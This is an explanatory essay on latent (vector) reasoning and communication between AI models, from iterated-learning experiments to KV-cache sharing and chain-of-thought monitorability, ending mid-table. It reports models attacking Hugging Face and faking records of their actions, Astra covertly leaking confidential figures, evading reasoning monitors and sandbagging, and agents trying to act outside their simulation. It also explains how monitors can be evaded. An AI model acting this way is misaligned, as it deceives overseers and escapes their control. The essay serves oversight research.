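A code that passes through several model versions has to survive being learned anew by each one, much as a human language does with each generation. Kirby, Cornish and Smith (2008), in *Cumulative cultural evolution in the laboratory*, studied this with people. They made up 27 random words for 27 pictures, which combined three shapes, three colours and three kinds of motion. Each volunteer studied about half the words and then had to name all the pictures, and those answers became the lessons for the next volunteer. None of the volunteers guessed that they were passing a language on.

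After the languages had passed through ten volunteers in each of four chains, they were much easier to learn, but only two to five words remained in each. In one chain, *tuge* meant anything that moved horizontally and *poi* meant anything that spiralled. New learners could name pictures they had never studied by applying these rules, but the language no longer distinguished colours.

In a second experiment, the researchers prevented this by removing ambiguous words from the lessons. The final languages had 12 to 23 words. In one of them, almost every word had separate parts for colour, shape and motion, so a learner needed only nine parts instead of 27 separate words. Learning from a small sample had made the language regular, and removing ambiguous words had kept it informative. According to *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure*, changes last only to the extent that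 later generations can learn them.

Neural networks can behave in a similar way. In *Compositional Languages Emerge in a Neural Iterated Learning Model*, Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020) had one network describe an object in invented symbols so that another could pick it out. In some runs, they replaced one or both networks with untrained ones at the start of each generation. In every version of the experiment, the networks ended up identifying objects nearly perfectly, but the pair that was never replaced had the least regular code. Untrained networks also learned regular codes faster than irregular ones. *The Emergence of Compositional Languages for Numeric Concepts Through Iterated Learning* (2019) found that fixed pairs did not develop regular codes, although it reports only one run per condition.

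A code can work perfectly for its current users and still be hard for a newcomer to learn. This is a concern for a model that writes only for itself. If each version starts from the previous version's weights, it inherits most of the codebook, so the code may never have to become easy to learn. The difficulty would appear only when the developer trained a model from scratch.

New learners don't always make a code regular. *Evolving language compositionality in a frequency-structured meaning space* (De Ponte, Gaines-White and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulation in which the language failed to pass from one generation to the next when some parts of meanings were more common than others. A regular code may also be unreadable to people. *Shaping Shared Languages* (2025) cites findings that artificial languages can adapt to suit language models, and an argument that models trained on generated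 text eventually produce uninterpretable junk.

A newcomer can sometimes learn a private code from examples alone. In *Learning a non-linguistic code for inferred rules from reward*, Capone (2026) trained one network to describe, in eight invented symbols, rules for changing coloured grids, and another to apply them. The second network got 15.8 percent of new three-step rules right. A replacement that learned the code from the first network's messages got 11 to 12 percent, a loss of about a quarter. With shuffled messages, it got 0.4 percent.

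The history of calculus shows how much documentation can help. In 1676, Isaac Newton sent Gottfried Leibniz a central statement of his calculus as a scrambled string of letters. Newton could later use it to prove that he'd had the idea, but nobody could build on it. Leibniz published his own notation in 1684, and by 1696 it was in a textbook. Mathematicians still write dy/dx because generations of authors have explained it in ordinary language.

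A model could do the same for its shorthand by keeping a glossary with entries such as "echo: a duplicate message from the card network". Each new term would need one line of explanation, and every later note could use the short form.

### Ways to keep old records usable

Re-encoding old records is often cheap. Many text memories use an embedding model, which turns each passage into a vector so that a program can search the passages by meaning. When the embedding model changes, the program has to encode every passage again. In tests by Goyal and Ray, this cost about 1.3 cents per history and raised accuracy from 42.6 to 54.5 percent. With only half the passages re-encoded, accuracy was 47.5 percent. The old and new vectors had the same length, so the software gave no warning that they didn't match.

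Large collections take longer to re-encode. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When the Bill Falls*, estimate that hundreds of millions of documents take days of computing on specialised chips. They also show that if the owner eventually wants to retire the old index, reusing the old vectors only postpones this work. Re-encoding is possible only because the owner still has the documents, so vectors that never had a text version can't be re-encoded this way.

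*Drift-Adapter* (2025) encodes a sample of documents with both the old and new embedding models, then trains a small network to translate new vectors into old ones. Each new query passes through this network before it is matched against the old index. *Multi-modal Knowledge Preserving Adapter for Embedding Backward Compatibility* (2026) instead adjusts the new vectors to keep them compatible with the old index.

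Zhao and colleagues argue that researchers should have compared translators with keeping the old model, since a translator is worth using only if it works better than that. In one typical upgrade, the old model put 83.4 percent of the relevant documents in its top ten results, and the new model put 88.1 percent there. To match the old model, a translator had to reach 94.7 percent of the new model's score, but the best of five kinds reached only 64 percent of it. Across all the upgrades, only one pairing beat the old model, by a margin too small to count as an improvement.

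Translators for KV caches have had mixed results. Tao and colleagues fitted one that raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy from 31.3 to 40.1 percent, but the same method lowered V4.1-Flash's accuracy from 61.5 to 40.1 percent with very long records. Shi and colleagues tested a small trained component that helps a model read stored caches. It did worse in 12 of 18 tests when a different version of the model had written the cache. Retraining the component recovered the loss and took about 20 GPU-hours per version, which would be a trivial expense for a large company.

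These translators all learned from documents that both models could encode, which produced matching pairs of vectors. Wordless thoughts provide no such pairs. A developer could give both models the same problem, but they might solve it in different ways, and then their vectors would not be translations of each other.

**Keeping the old weights.** A model's weights are easy to store. DeepSeek-V4-Flash has 284 billion parameters, which take up 284 gigabytes at one byte each. The developer also has to keep hardware and software that can run the model. Many customers can use leading models only through an online service, and they lose access when the developer retires a version. Even if the weights are available, the old model would have to convert its vectors into text, and the new model would receive only what the old one could express that way.

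Storing both vectors and text seems the best solution, and the text takes up almost no extra space. In a model with 60 layers and vectors of 4,096 entries, a record of 10,000 tokens can take up about 10 gigabytes as a KV cache, compared with about 40 kilobytes as text. When the model changes, the owner can delete the vectors and make new ones from the text.

But storing both text and vectors works only if the text contains what later readers will need. If a model thinks in vectors and then writes a summary, the summary can leave things out, as the notes by Llama and Qwen did. *13 Arguments* adds that a model whose concepts are far from natural language would have to do extra work to translate them. Anyone who stores both has also largely accepted the argument for readable records, because the text becomes the lasting record and the vectors a faster way to use it. Goyal and Ray note that the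 owner of full transcripts also has to protect private information and delete it on schedule.

### Records and discarded thoughts

Most of a model's thoughts have no later use. If version 1 spends 10,000 latent steps tracing the duplicate refunds and then writes two clear sentences about them, the project loses little when the vectors disappear. The same weights wrote and read the vectors during the run, so the codebook stayed the same. The need for lasting records is therefore a reason to write down results in a readable form, but it gives little reason to avoid thinking in vectors.

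How much this matters depends on what the finished work already records. If version 1 adds an automatic test that fails whenever the duplicate check is missing, version 4 can find out why the check is there without a note. A computer-checkable proof contains most of what later mathematicians need, however the model found it. By contrast, a finished program rarely shows which other designs the model considered or why it rejected them. Without a record, a later version may spend days retrying them.

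It is also hard to know in advance which thoughts will matter. An investigator might want to know in October what version 1 was thinking in January, even though nobody had planned to record it. Readable reasoning takes up so little space that a company can save all of it just in case. If the company saved vectors instead, the investigator would also need the January weights and a way to interpret the vectors.

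## Sharing a code between AI systems

A private code can also fail between systems that run at the same time. If one company's model plans a project and another company's model writes the program, the second model can't use the first model's vectors unless something translates them. According to *Dual-Cache Latent Space Communication between Heterogeneous Language Models* (2026), deployed teams of AI agents still coordinate entirely in natural language. But researchers have found several ways for models to share a private code, and copies of the same model don't need a translator.

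### How a code comes to be shared

In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis explained how a signal can acquire a meaning without prior agreement. In a signalling game, a sender sees the situation and chooses a signal. A receiver sees only the signal and chooses an action, and both win if the action suits the situation. In one of Lewis's examples, a sexton signals to Paul Revere by hanging one lantern in a church tower if the British army is coming by land and two if it is coming by sea. The opposite code would work just as well if both men used it.

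With n situations and n signals, there are n! perfect codes, which means two for the lanterns, six for three signals and 3,628,800 for ten. Suppose two pairs of players each settle on one of these codes at random. A sender from one pair and a receiver from the other will agree on an average of one signal, however many there are, which is no better than guessing.

Neural networks can learn a shared code through training. In the driving game used by Andreas and colleagues, who coined the term "neuralese", both players follow the same policy and send each other vectors of 64 numbers. When the receiver makes a mistake, training passes the error back through the message to the sender, so sending and receiving improve together. But two networks trained separately would have no reason to arrive at the same code.

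### Translating a message by what it makes a listener believe

Translation programs usually learn from pairs of sentences that mean the same thing, but no such pairs exist for English and the networks' code. Andreas and colleagues instead compared what a listener would conclude from each message. They used records of people describing the same things or playing the same game, and looked for the English phrase with the smallest mismatch for each vector:

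mismatch = average of ln [P(situation | vector) / P(situation | phrase)]

The average is over the situations in which a network would send the vector. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that the other car is entering the intersection when a network sends a particular vector, an 80 percent chance when people write "going in", and a 20 percent chance when they write "waiting". The mismatch for "going in" is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.2), or about 0.04. The mismatch for "waiting" is about 1.15, so "going in" is the better translation.

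Matching actions instead of beliefs could produce misleading translations. Andreas and colleagues imagine translating "hexagon" into a language that only distinguishes shapes with few sides from shapes with many. "Many" gives the listener the more accurate belief. But if the listener has to pull one lever for large shapes and another for small ones, "few" might be the only word that gets it to pull the right lever. Andreas and colleagues chose to match beliefs because they wanted to understand the networks.

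They also proved, for a simplified game, that accurate beliefs limit the loss in performance. If the mismatch is at most D, the average reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, falls by at most √(2D). A mismatch of 0.04 could lower the reward by up to 0.28. Above 0.5, the theorem gives no useful limit because √(2D) is greater than 1, the largest possible loss.

The table shows how often the listener identified what the sender was describing, as a percentage. Guessing would get 50 percent right.

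| Game | Network to network, own code | Network to person, translated | Person to network, translated | Person to person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 100 | 86 | 73 | 83 |
| Photographs of birds | 95 | 75 | 60 | 77 |
| Driving | 85 | 57 | 61 | 77 |

A simple program stood in for the human listener, and it agreed with real people's choices 77 to 83 percent of the time. Translation worked well for colours, where the networks' messages were slightly more useful than people's own descriptions. It worked much less well for driving, where a network using a person's translated messages completed 67 percent of games, compared with 64 percent for random translations and 71 percent for two networks using their own code.

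This method can choose only from phrases people have already used, which in the driving game were one to three words long. It also needs a way to generate the situations a message might describe, which is possible for two cars on a small grid but much harder for a vector from the middle of a long mathematical argument.

### Passing on a KV cache

Language models can also share their working directly, without anyone finding out what it means. The simplest case is a team of agents that all run on the same model. Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, describe LatentMAS, in which a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver work on a problem in turn:

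1. The planner reads the question and takes up to 80 latent steps like Coconut's, except that a fixed matrix adjusts each vector to resemble an ordinary input.
2. The program places the planner's KV cache in front of the critic's, so the critic can attend to the planner's work as if it were its own.
3. The critic and the refiner do the same, and the solver writes the answer in text.

This needs no training, because the same weights write and read the cache. *Agent Primitives* (2026), which describes a similar system, states that the agents must share their parameters and their way of marking positions in the text.

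Different models need a translator between their caches. *Cache-to-Cache* (Fu, Min and colleagues, 2025) trained a small network, called a fuser, to add information from one model's cache to another's after both had processed the same question, without changing either model. Training a fuser took 45 to 54 GPU-hours, though fewer than nine were enough to reach about the same accuracy on one test.

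In *See What I See, Know What I Think*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an adapter to reproduce the cache the receiver would have computed itself, then tuned it on questions. With this adapter, the receiver can answer a question it has never read. In *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models*, Kvedaras and Rasymas (2026) used translated caches to hand a whole conversation to another model so that it didn't have to reread the conversation.

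| Work | Models | What needed training | Accuracy compared with text | Speed or computation compared with text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues (LatentMAS) | Copies of one Qwen3 or Llama 3 model, with 3 to 14 billion parameters | Nothing | 2.8 to 4.6 percent higher on average | About four times as fast |
| Fu and colleagues (Cache-to-Cache) | Qwen3-0.6B receiving from Qwen2.5-0.5B, Llama 3.2 1B or Qwen3-4B-Base | A fuser for each pair and direction | 3.1 to 5.4 points higher on average | 1.5 to 14 times as fast |
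| Chen and colleagues | Qwen3 models of 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, in all six directions | An adapter for each pair and direction | 6 to 22 points higher on competition mathematics, but lower on a general-knowledge test | Less computation in all six pairs |
| Kvedaras and Rasymas | Two Kimi models, and Qwen3.5-27B with Qwen3.8-27B | Maps between caches for each pair | About the same as rereading | First token 19 to 47 times sooner after 64,000 tokens |

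Sharing caches is faster than sending text mainly because the sender doesn't have to write a message. In one Cache-to-Cache test, the text method took 1.6 seconds per question, including 1.3 seconds for the sender to write its message, while fusing the caches took 0.09 seconds. But a model working alone doesn't have to write messages either. On a competition mathematics test, Qwen3-14B took 1,018 seconds alone, 4,554 as a team writing text and 1,149 as a LatentMAS team. The LatentMAS team took about as long as the single model and solved one more problem out of 30.

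Accuracy improves much less than the capacity of vectors would suggest. Zou and colleagues calculate that latent reasoning in a model this size could be 471 times as efficient as text. But on six general tests, LatentMAS beat the equivalent text team by only 1.4 percentage points on average, and the text team did slightly better in four of 18 comparisons.

Some of the Cache-to-Cache gain also has little to do with communication. With Qwen2.5-0.5B as the sender, the receiver averaged 48.0 percent on four tests, compared with 42.6 percent when the sender wrote text. When Fu and colleagues used a copy of the receiver as the sender, the receiver still averaged 46.4 percent. The copy had no information that the receiver lacked, so most of the lead over text probably came from the trained fuser and the extra processing.

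Hiding the question from the receiver is a better test of communication. When Chen and colleagues did this, Cache-to-Cache got at most 3 percent of competition mathematics problems right, while their own method got 64 to 82 percent. On school mathematics, their method got 82 to 91 percent right and text messages got 19 to 57 percent. But a text message that repeated the question would presumably have done much better, since one of these pairs of models got 89 percent right using text when the receiver could also read the question.

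Chen and colleagues also measured how much of the sender's cache the receiver needs. When the receiver had already read the question, 10 of the cache's 288 parts gave nearly the same accuracy as all of them, but without the question, accuracy was still low with 150 parts. An agent that shares most of the sender's context can therefore manage with a small message, while an agent without that context needs most of the cache.

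A translated cache can also lose exact details. When Kvedaras and Rasymas translated from one Kimi model to the other, the receiver at first found a particular fact in a long text only 9 percent of the time. This rose to 99 percent once their program also worked out which tokens the original text contained and gave them to the translator, so exact recall still depended on having the words.

### The number of translators

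Suppose 20 AI systems each have their own code. Translating directly between every pair requires 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 translators, or 380 if each works in only one direction. If all the systems can translate to and from one common code, 20 two-way adapters are enough. A new system then needs one adapter instead of 20 translators.

Updates make the difference larger. When one system changes its code, 19 translators go out of date. If each system changes its code every three months, and the changes come one at a time, the group has to retrain 1,520 translators a year, compared with 80 adapters for a common code.

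In *Latent Space Communication via K-V Cache Alignment*, Dery, Yahav and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind built a common code for small Gemma-2 models. Each model had one adapter to move its cache into a shared vector space and another to move caches out of it. After training adapters for three models, they added a fourth using only its connections with two of them. The new model could also exchange caches with the remaining one, with only a mild loss in performance.

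The models had 100 to 400 million parameters and all used the same vocabulary. The main test was how well they predicted the rest of a short text. Each adapter was about a quarter of the size of its model. At that ratio, a model with 300 billion parameters would need adapters totalling 150 billion, though relatively smaller adapters might be enough for larger models.

A common code may also carry less than a code made for one pair. In a trial by Fu and colleagues, Qwen3-0.6B scored 51 percent on a general-knowledge test when it received Qwen3-4B-Base's cache through a shared space. In another experiment, it scored 61 percent with a fuser trained for that pair. With a different sender, the two methods did about equally well. Fu and colleagues describe the shared space as a first exploration, so better training might close the gap.

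The number of translators matters less if each one is easy to build, and different models seem to represent text in similar ways. Dery and colleagues took two models that differed only in their random starting weights and gave one the other's cache. Without translation, the receiver was as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 140 equally likely tokens, compared with the usual 22. A linear map, one of the simplest kinds of translator, removed almost all of the added uncertainty.

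Training such a map normally requires running the same texts through both models, but wordless thoughts have no corresponding text. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) introduced vec2vec, a method that needs no matching examples. It translates between two models' embeddings, which are single vectors that each summarise a passage, using a separate collection from each model. It trains adapters so that translated vectors resemble the other model's own, and so that a vector translated there and back ends up close to the original. An embedding mostly records what a passage is about, so this is only weak evidence that the method could translate a half-finished argument.

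Training 380 one-way fusers at 50 GPU-hours each would take 19,000 GPU-hours, or about $38,000 at two dollars an hour. Fu and colleagues used very small models, so the cost for leading models would be far higher, but a large company could probably still afford it. Getting the caches may be harder than paying for the training, because training a fuser requires the caches of both models, and companies that sell access to their models generally provide only text.

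### Why English has a head start

A shared standard would let 20 systems communicate through 20 adapters instead of 190 pairwise translators. The standard could be English, Chinese, a vector space or one popular model's cache format. But models already learn to read and write English during pre-training, so developers would not need to build separate adapters for it.

English also has an enormous supply of documents to learn from, and software that searches, stores and compares text. Developers have written standards for how agents exchange text, such as Anthropic's Model Context Protocol and Google's Agent2Agent. A vector code would need its own software and standards, and a way to include users, who give instructions in words and expect answers they can read.

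A vector standard would also have to keep up with changes in how models work. Kvedaras and Rasymas compared recent open models from seven developers and found that, within a year, all but Meta had moved their newest model away from the plain KV cache. Some now combine two or three kinds of stored vectors. A text standard doesn't depend on these formats, because each model converts the text into its own format as it reads.

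The first company to adopt a new standard gains little from it, because nobody else can read the messages. This problem disappears if one company controls all the agents. Twenty copies of the same model, for example, need no translators or adapters. This exception is important because a developer can easily run a large team of agents on a single model.

Copies of a model still have to send each other a lot of data. Sending a 10-gigabyte cache takes about 0.8 seconds over a connection of 100 gigabits per second, as in a data centre, but 80 seconds at one gigabit per second. Copies also stop being identical if the developer trains them for different jobs or updates only some of them.

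Private codes are therefore most likely to appear first inside teams that run on one company's models in one place. Such a team could still use English with everyone else. A vector code that works well within one company would show very little about whether separate companies could agree on one.

### Shared phrases among agents that write text

Agents can also develop shared terms while writing ordinary text. In 2025, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli studied this in a controlled setting by pairing language models at random and rewarding them when both chose the same name from a fixed list. Each agent remembered only its own recent rounds, yet whole groups settled on a single name. This is Lewis's game with a larger population, and again no name was better than the others.

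Emergence World, an experiment by the New York laboratory Emergence, gave agents far more freedom. Eight small populations lived in simulated towns for days or weeks, with jobs, memories and a currency. Baronchelli (2026), in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*, reports that nobody told the agents to invent expressions or rewarded them for doing so. Agents in one town came to call independent reviewers "cold hands". Agents elsewhere warned each other that "the ledger remembers", meaning that the group would hold an agent's past behaviour against it.

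SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026), which draws on a Guardian report, reports that agents used the ledger phrase more than 5,000 times. Much of the conversation around it was incomprehensible on first reading. Tony Thorne, director of a slang archive at King's College London, compared the transcripts to *Finnegans Wake*.

The agents' language is less mysterious than Euronews' *AI chatbots developed a secret language that baffled humans, study says* (2026) makes it sound. The published phrases use English words and grammar. Anyone with the transcripts can work out what an expression means, without the agents' help, by looking up where it first appeared and how the agents used it afterwards. The phrases are therefore jargon, although a supervisor who sees only one message may not understand them.

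Researchers could tell jargon from an unreadable language by giving a fresh copy of the model the full transcripts and asking it to predict what the other agents will do in response to a new message. If it predicts this as well as an agent from the town does, the terms are learnable jargon. If it can't, the messages probably depend on something that isn't in the text.

*AI agents in the wild spontaneously develop shared vocabularies* (Baronchelli and colleagues, 2026) tracked new names through 2.56 million messages from 44,845 agents or accounts in the eight towns, 40 simpler simulated worlds and a public social network. Agents coined many names, but few became shared, and those caught on mostly among agents close to whoever had coined them. In the towns and on the social network, agents adopted shorter names more often than longer ones. The names that spread across a town within hours were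 mostly for tools and proposals.

Shared jargon can also help agents do things their developers don't want. When agents in one simulated town tried to write outside the simulation, a burst of new names followed. Baronchelli also describes agents in OpenAI evaluations that discovered a shared message board and developed conventions for identifying themselves. They didn't need an unreadable code for this, and investigators could study the messages afterwards.

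In follow-up experiments by Baronchelli and colleagues, separate populations settled on different conventions, as expected from the signalling game. If two such groups had to work together, each would have to learn the other's terms or return to the plain English both already knew.

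## Working with people who cannot read the code

A model that reasons in vectors can still take instructions and write its answers in English, but people lose the record of how it reached those answers. Suppose a bank has an agent move its customer records to a new database overnight. The agent concludes that 400 accounts with no recent activity are closed, and leaves them out.

| What people want to do | With readable reasoning | With only the agent's actions and final report |
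|---|---|---|
| Debug | An engineer searches for "400" and finds the wrong assumption | The engineer sees that records are missing but has to guess why |
| Correct the plan midway | A monitor can object before the agent acts | Nobody can object until the agent starts leaving records out |
| Check the result | A reviewer sees that the agent compared only 50 records | The reviewer has to work out which checks the agent made, or repeat them |
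| Assign responsibility | The bank can see whether the agent misread its instructions or ignored them | The agent can explain itself afterwards, but may not give its actual reason |
| Notice misconduct | The agent writes that it will switch off a log to save time | The log is off, which could be an accident |

People who cannot read an agent's reasoning can still see its actions, so they mostly miss its reasons for them. This matters most when misconduct and honest failure look the same. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the example of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly at a task such as safety research. Poor results could equally mean that the model lacks the ability.

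Investigators have already depended on written reasoning. In July 2026, several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face without being told to. Kahn quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network as saying that reading the models' reasoning was one of the only ways to work out what had happened. Greenblatt, who took part in an outside investigation, pointed out that the models had also faked records of their own actions. If they could have planned at length in vectors, they could have invented a whole false history without any sign of it in their written reasoning.

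Most readers of AI reasoning are programs, since there is too much text for any person to read. According to METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), AI companies, outside organisations and governments already use AI models to monitor other models. These monitors can read English without special training, but they can't read another model's vectors.

### The 2025 position paper

Korbak and colleagues gave two reasons why a model's misconduct might show up in its written reasoning. The model may need to write out its reasoning to complete a hard task, and it may do so out of habit on easier ones. Necessity is the better safeguard, because a model can drop a habit without losing any ability.

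A model's need to write out its reasoning becomes a weaker safeguard as hidden reasoning improves, because fewer tasks then require written notes. The notes may also omit the incriminating part of the reasoning, and some harmful acts, such as deleting a file, need hardly any reasoning.

The paper recommended that developers create standard tests of monitorability, publish the results in system cards (the safety reports that accompany new models), and use them when deciding what to train and release. For example, a developer might go back to an earlier version of a model if training made it harder to monitor. Developers should also explain any decision to use an architecture without readable reasoning.

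Korbak and colleagues thought developers could justify making a model's reasoning slightly less readable if supervising that reasoning directly made the model behave much better. They made no recommendation on showing the reasoning to users, because complaints might push companies to train the reasoning to look harmless.

### What OpenAI found in Astra

OpenAI ran tests of this kind on GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A second model, the monitor, answered questions about what the tested model had done, such as whether a hint had influenced its answer. The monitor saw the written reasoning alone, the actions and outputs alone, or both.

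The monitor did worse with Astra than with Sol at most reasoning lengths when it saw only the reasoning. Most of the gap arose because Astra wrote less reasoning, and sometimes none. The gap narrowed when both models wrote the same amount, but it remained in some tests. In one of these, a patient's stated opinion changed Astra's medical answers, but Astra justified them on other grounds in its written reasoning.

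The monitor did better with Astra when it saw only the actions. That offers limited reassurance, since in one test Astra was easier to catch because it was worse at hiding. Both models secretly passed on confidential figures in that test, but Sol hid them in acrostics and image data, while Astra put them in conspicuous coded comments.

Astra can also control what it writes in its reasoning, which OpenAI had earlier found reasoning models struggled to do. The new tests told models, for example, to avoid certain words or alternate capital and small letters. In reasoning of about 1,000 tokens, Astra followed the instruction 60.9 percent of the time, Sol 16.1 percent and GPT-5.5 1.7 percent. When told not to think about a trivia question, Astra described a sunlit desk and a mug, then gave the right answer.

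In another test, OpenAI told the models to sabotage a reconstruction of its own systems while doing an ordinary coding job. Astra was much better than Sol at evading a monitor that read only the reasoning, but it almost never got past a specialised monitor that saw everything. Sandbagging was harder to catch. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably detect covert sandbagging, as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, a post that collects the evidence and public reactions.

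OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide necessary reasoning inside unrelated text, and infers that it may be able to evade monitoring only for misconduct that needs no written reasoning. *Astra is hard to monitor* objects that a revolutionary whose notebook is read by the secret police can still write train times in it. This seems right, because a model could write down all the innocent parts of a plan and keep only the incriminating steps in its hidden states. Its capacity for unwritten reasoning therefore limits how difficult the hardest hidden step can be, but the whole plan could be much longer.

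The cause of the decline is uncertain. OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not significantly reward or penalise the reasoning directly, and says the change in control over written reasoning is not due to architecture. It found that this control rose along with the ability to solve problems without written reasoning. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, writes that models now mix reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, and that developers have to supervise those messages. *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that the decline is too large for greater ability alone to explain.

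Astra seems to misbehave less than Sol. In simulations of 54,218 internal coding tasks, OpenAI's monitor raised 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol. But a monitor could also raise fewer flags because a model is harder to read, so this comparison depends partly on the monitor's ability to read the models, which the other tests found to be declining.

### The dispute

The argument began with The Information's report on Astra's loops, before OpenAI published these results. Greenblatt wrote that this "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". He worried less about Astra itself than about later models, which could repeat their layers many more times and do almost all their reasoning in vectors.

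Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, welcomed Pachocki's assurance that Astra's depth was limited but warned of a race to the bottom and urged him to help set an industry standard. All three men had signed the 2025 position paper.

OpenAI has since said in its system card that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. The card doesn't give the limit, so nobody outside the company can tell how close Astra is to it. Pachocki also writes that OpenAI's ability to rely on this kind of monitoring is "progressively diminishing", though he hopes to improve it.

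Joshua Achiam, also at OpenAI, thinks readable reasoning was always too fragile to be a long-term safeguard. He thinks it is worth trying to protect, but he expects any strategy that depends on it to fail eventually and wants researchers to make models understandable in other ways. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replied that even if a useful method will eventually fail, that is no reason to break it early when there is nothing to replace it.

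Achiam is probably right about the long term, since models need fewer written steps as they improve, but Shavit's point is the better guide to what developers should do now. A company can keep the written reasoning while it works on other methods, and compare them with it. The case for giving up the written reasoning would be stronger if protecting it took money and attention away from a better method, but nobody in the exchange showed that it does.

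### Who bears the costs

Readable reasoning helps developers notice when a model is exploiting a flaw in its training, when a test is broken, and when the model knows it is being tested. When they can't read the reasoning, they have to find these problems from the model's actions alone, which slows research.

Users often can't see a model's raw reasoning. OpenAI hid it when it released o1-preview in 2024. According to Pachocki, this was mainly to avoid pressure to make it look good, and also to stop competitors from training on it. Users therefore depend on the developer's monitoring and share the harm when it fails. So do people who have never used the model, and the investigators and courts that have to establish what happened.

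Suppose switching to vectors would save a developer $10 million a year in computing but add $6 million in debugging costs and $20 million in expected harm to other people. The developer would gain $4 million by switching, although everyone together would lose $16 million. If the developer had to pay for even a quarter of the harm to others, it would lose money by switching.

Keeping reasoning readable can also take more computation. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one that reasons briefly, and that the smaller model is easier to monitor but uses more computation overall. A developer under pressure to cut prices may not choose the smaller model. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) warns that technical and commercial pressures could end this kind of oversight.

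Micah Carroll, who works on safety at OpenAI, is more hopeful. He expects monitorability to become a bottleneck for responsible developers quite soon, because small flaws in a model's behaviour do more damage as the model becomes more capable. But developers can only act on risks they recognise, and poor monitoring makes risks harder to recognise.

For now, developers will probably keep most reasoning in text, because replacing text with vectors would create problems for the developers themselves and published experiments show little gain from it. If that gain becomes large, they will probably switch, because the developer would receive most of the benefit and bear only part of the harm, and each company would worry that its competitors might switch first.

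Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking architecture on monitorability* would at least let outsiders see such a switch coming. Companies would publish independently verified reports on the serial depth of their most capable models, including models they use only internally. Evaluators could verify the reports through staff interviews and a whistleblower channel, without seeing the designs. Such reports would have settled much of the argument about Astra's depth. But if OpenAI is right about the causes, they would not have shown most of the decline in monitorability, because it came from factors other than serial depth.

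### Whether the text shows the computation

All this assumes that the written reasoning is related to how the model reached its answer. If a model reaches an answer internally and then writes a plausible justification, people lose much less when the text disappears.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, tested whether written reasoning shows when a model has committed to an answer, using nine open models and seven problem sets. After each written step, they estimated from the hidden state the probability the model gave to the correct answer, and counted the model as committed if that probability was above 30 percent. They then checked whether the answer had appeared in the text. The two measures agreed at only 61.9 percent of steps, with averages for single models and problem sets ranging from 4 to 92 percent.

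In 58 percent of the mismatches, the model kept writing while its internal estimate hardly changed. Replacing the text of such steps with other text lowered accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, so some written reasoning evidently does not help the model reach its answer. The agreement also tended to be lower where written reasoning improved accuracy most, so written reasoning can be necessary for the answer and still be a poor guide to when the model reached it.

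But a monitor rarely needs to know when the model found the answer. A bank, for example, wants to know that its agent treated 400 accounts as closed, and a justification the agent wrote after reaching its answer might still mention that. A model may also name the correct option while it is still comparing several, and the measure would wrongly count that as having reached the answer.

Written reasoning can also strongly influence the answer. When Chang and colleagues replaced a model's written reasoning with reasoning from a different problem, 95 percent of its answers changed. Doing the same with a latent reasoner's vectors changed only 2.5 percent of answers. In that experiment, the text was a much better guide to what determined the answer than the vectors were.

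In the tests on Astra and Sol, monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions, even though the reasoning was incomplete. The objection is correct that written reasoning is an unreliable record of the computation, but these results contradict its conclusion that losing that record would make little difference.

Developers may also be able to make the text more informative. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes three ways monitoring can fail: the information may be missing from the text, it may be there in a form nobody can follow, or it may be clear but the monitor draws the wrong conclusion. Training models to be monitorable improved the results in several settings. Nobody knows yet whether the improvement would survive further training or hold for a model trying to evade the monitor.

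### Three ways to read a vector

If text does give way to vectors, people will need some way to read them. There are three main methods.

**Projecting onto words.** The logit lens takes the operation that normally turns a model's final hidden state into token probabilities and applies it to other vectors, such as those from earlier layers or latent steps. Halfway through a sum, the most probable token might be "132". Chang and colleagues found that the top token matched the corresponding written step 38 percent of the time. The method takes little compute, but it can only give single tokens, so it is least useful for ideas that no word expresses.

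**Training a probe.** A probe is a small program that learns to recognise one property from labelled examples. Researchers might collect 1,000 vectors from cases in which a model relied on a hint and 1,000 from cases in which it didn't. The trained probe then scores each new vector for that property. Probes need very little computation, but they find only properties that someone thought to look for and could label.

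**Translating into text.** A translator is a language model trained to describe another model's vectors in sentences. Unlike a probe, it could reveal something nobody had thought to look for. But it could also fluently describe something that isn't in the vectors, because a language model can often guess plausible reasoning.

### Comparing written and latent reasoning

*Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) compared these methods on versions of one small model, Llama 3.2 1B. One version wrote out its reasoning. Two others, CODI and SIM-CoT, used vectors instead. SIM-CoT trains a translator alongside the model to turn each vector into a written step.

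Each model answered every question twice, once with a hint such as "I think the answer is 1020" and once without. The researchers counted the model as relying on the hint if the hint changed its answer to the suggested one. The monitor saw only the run with the hint. It couldn't just check whether the answer matched the hint, because the hints were always correct and the model might have reached the same answer without them. Not all the models followed hints at first, so the researchers trained them to.

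The table shows how often a monitor would score a random case of reliance above a random case without it. Guessing would give 0.50. The "new" columns cover problems from a different collection than the one the monitor trained on, and the "familiar" figures are calculated from the reported changes between the two.

| Model and what the monitor read | Maths, familiar | Maths, new | Everyday questions, familiar | Everyday questions, new |
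|---|---|---|---|---|
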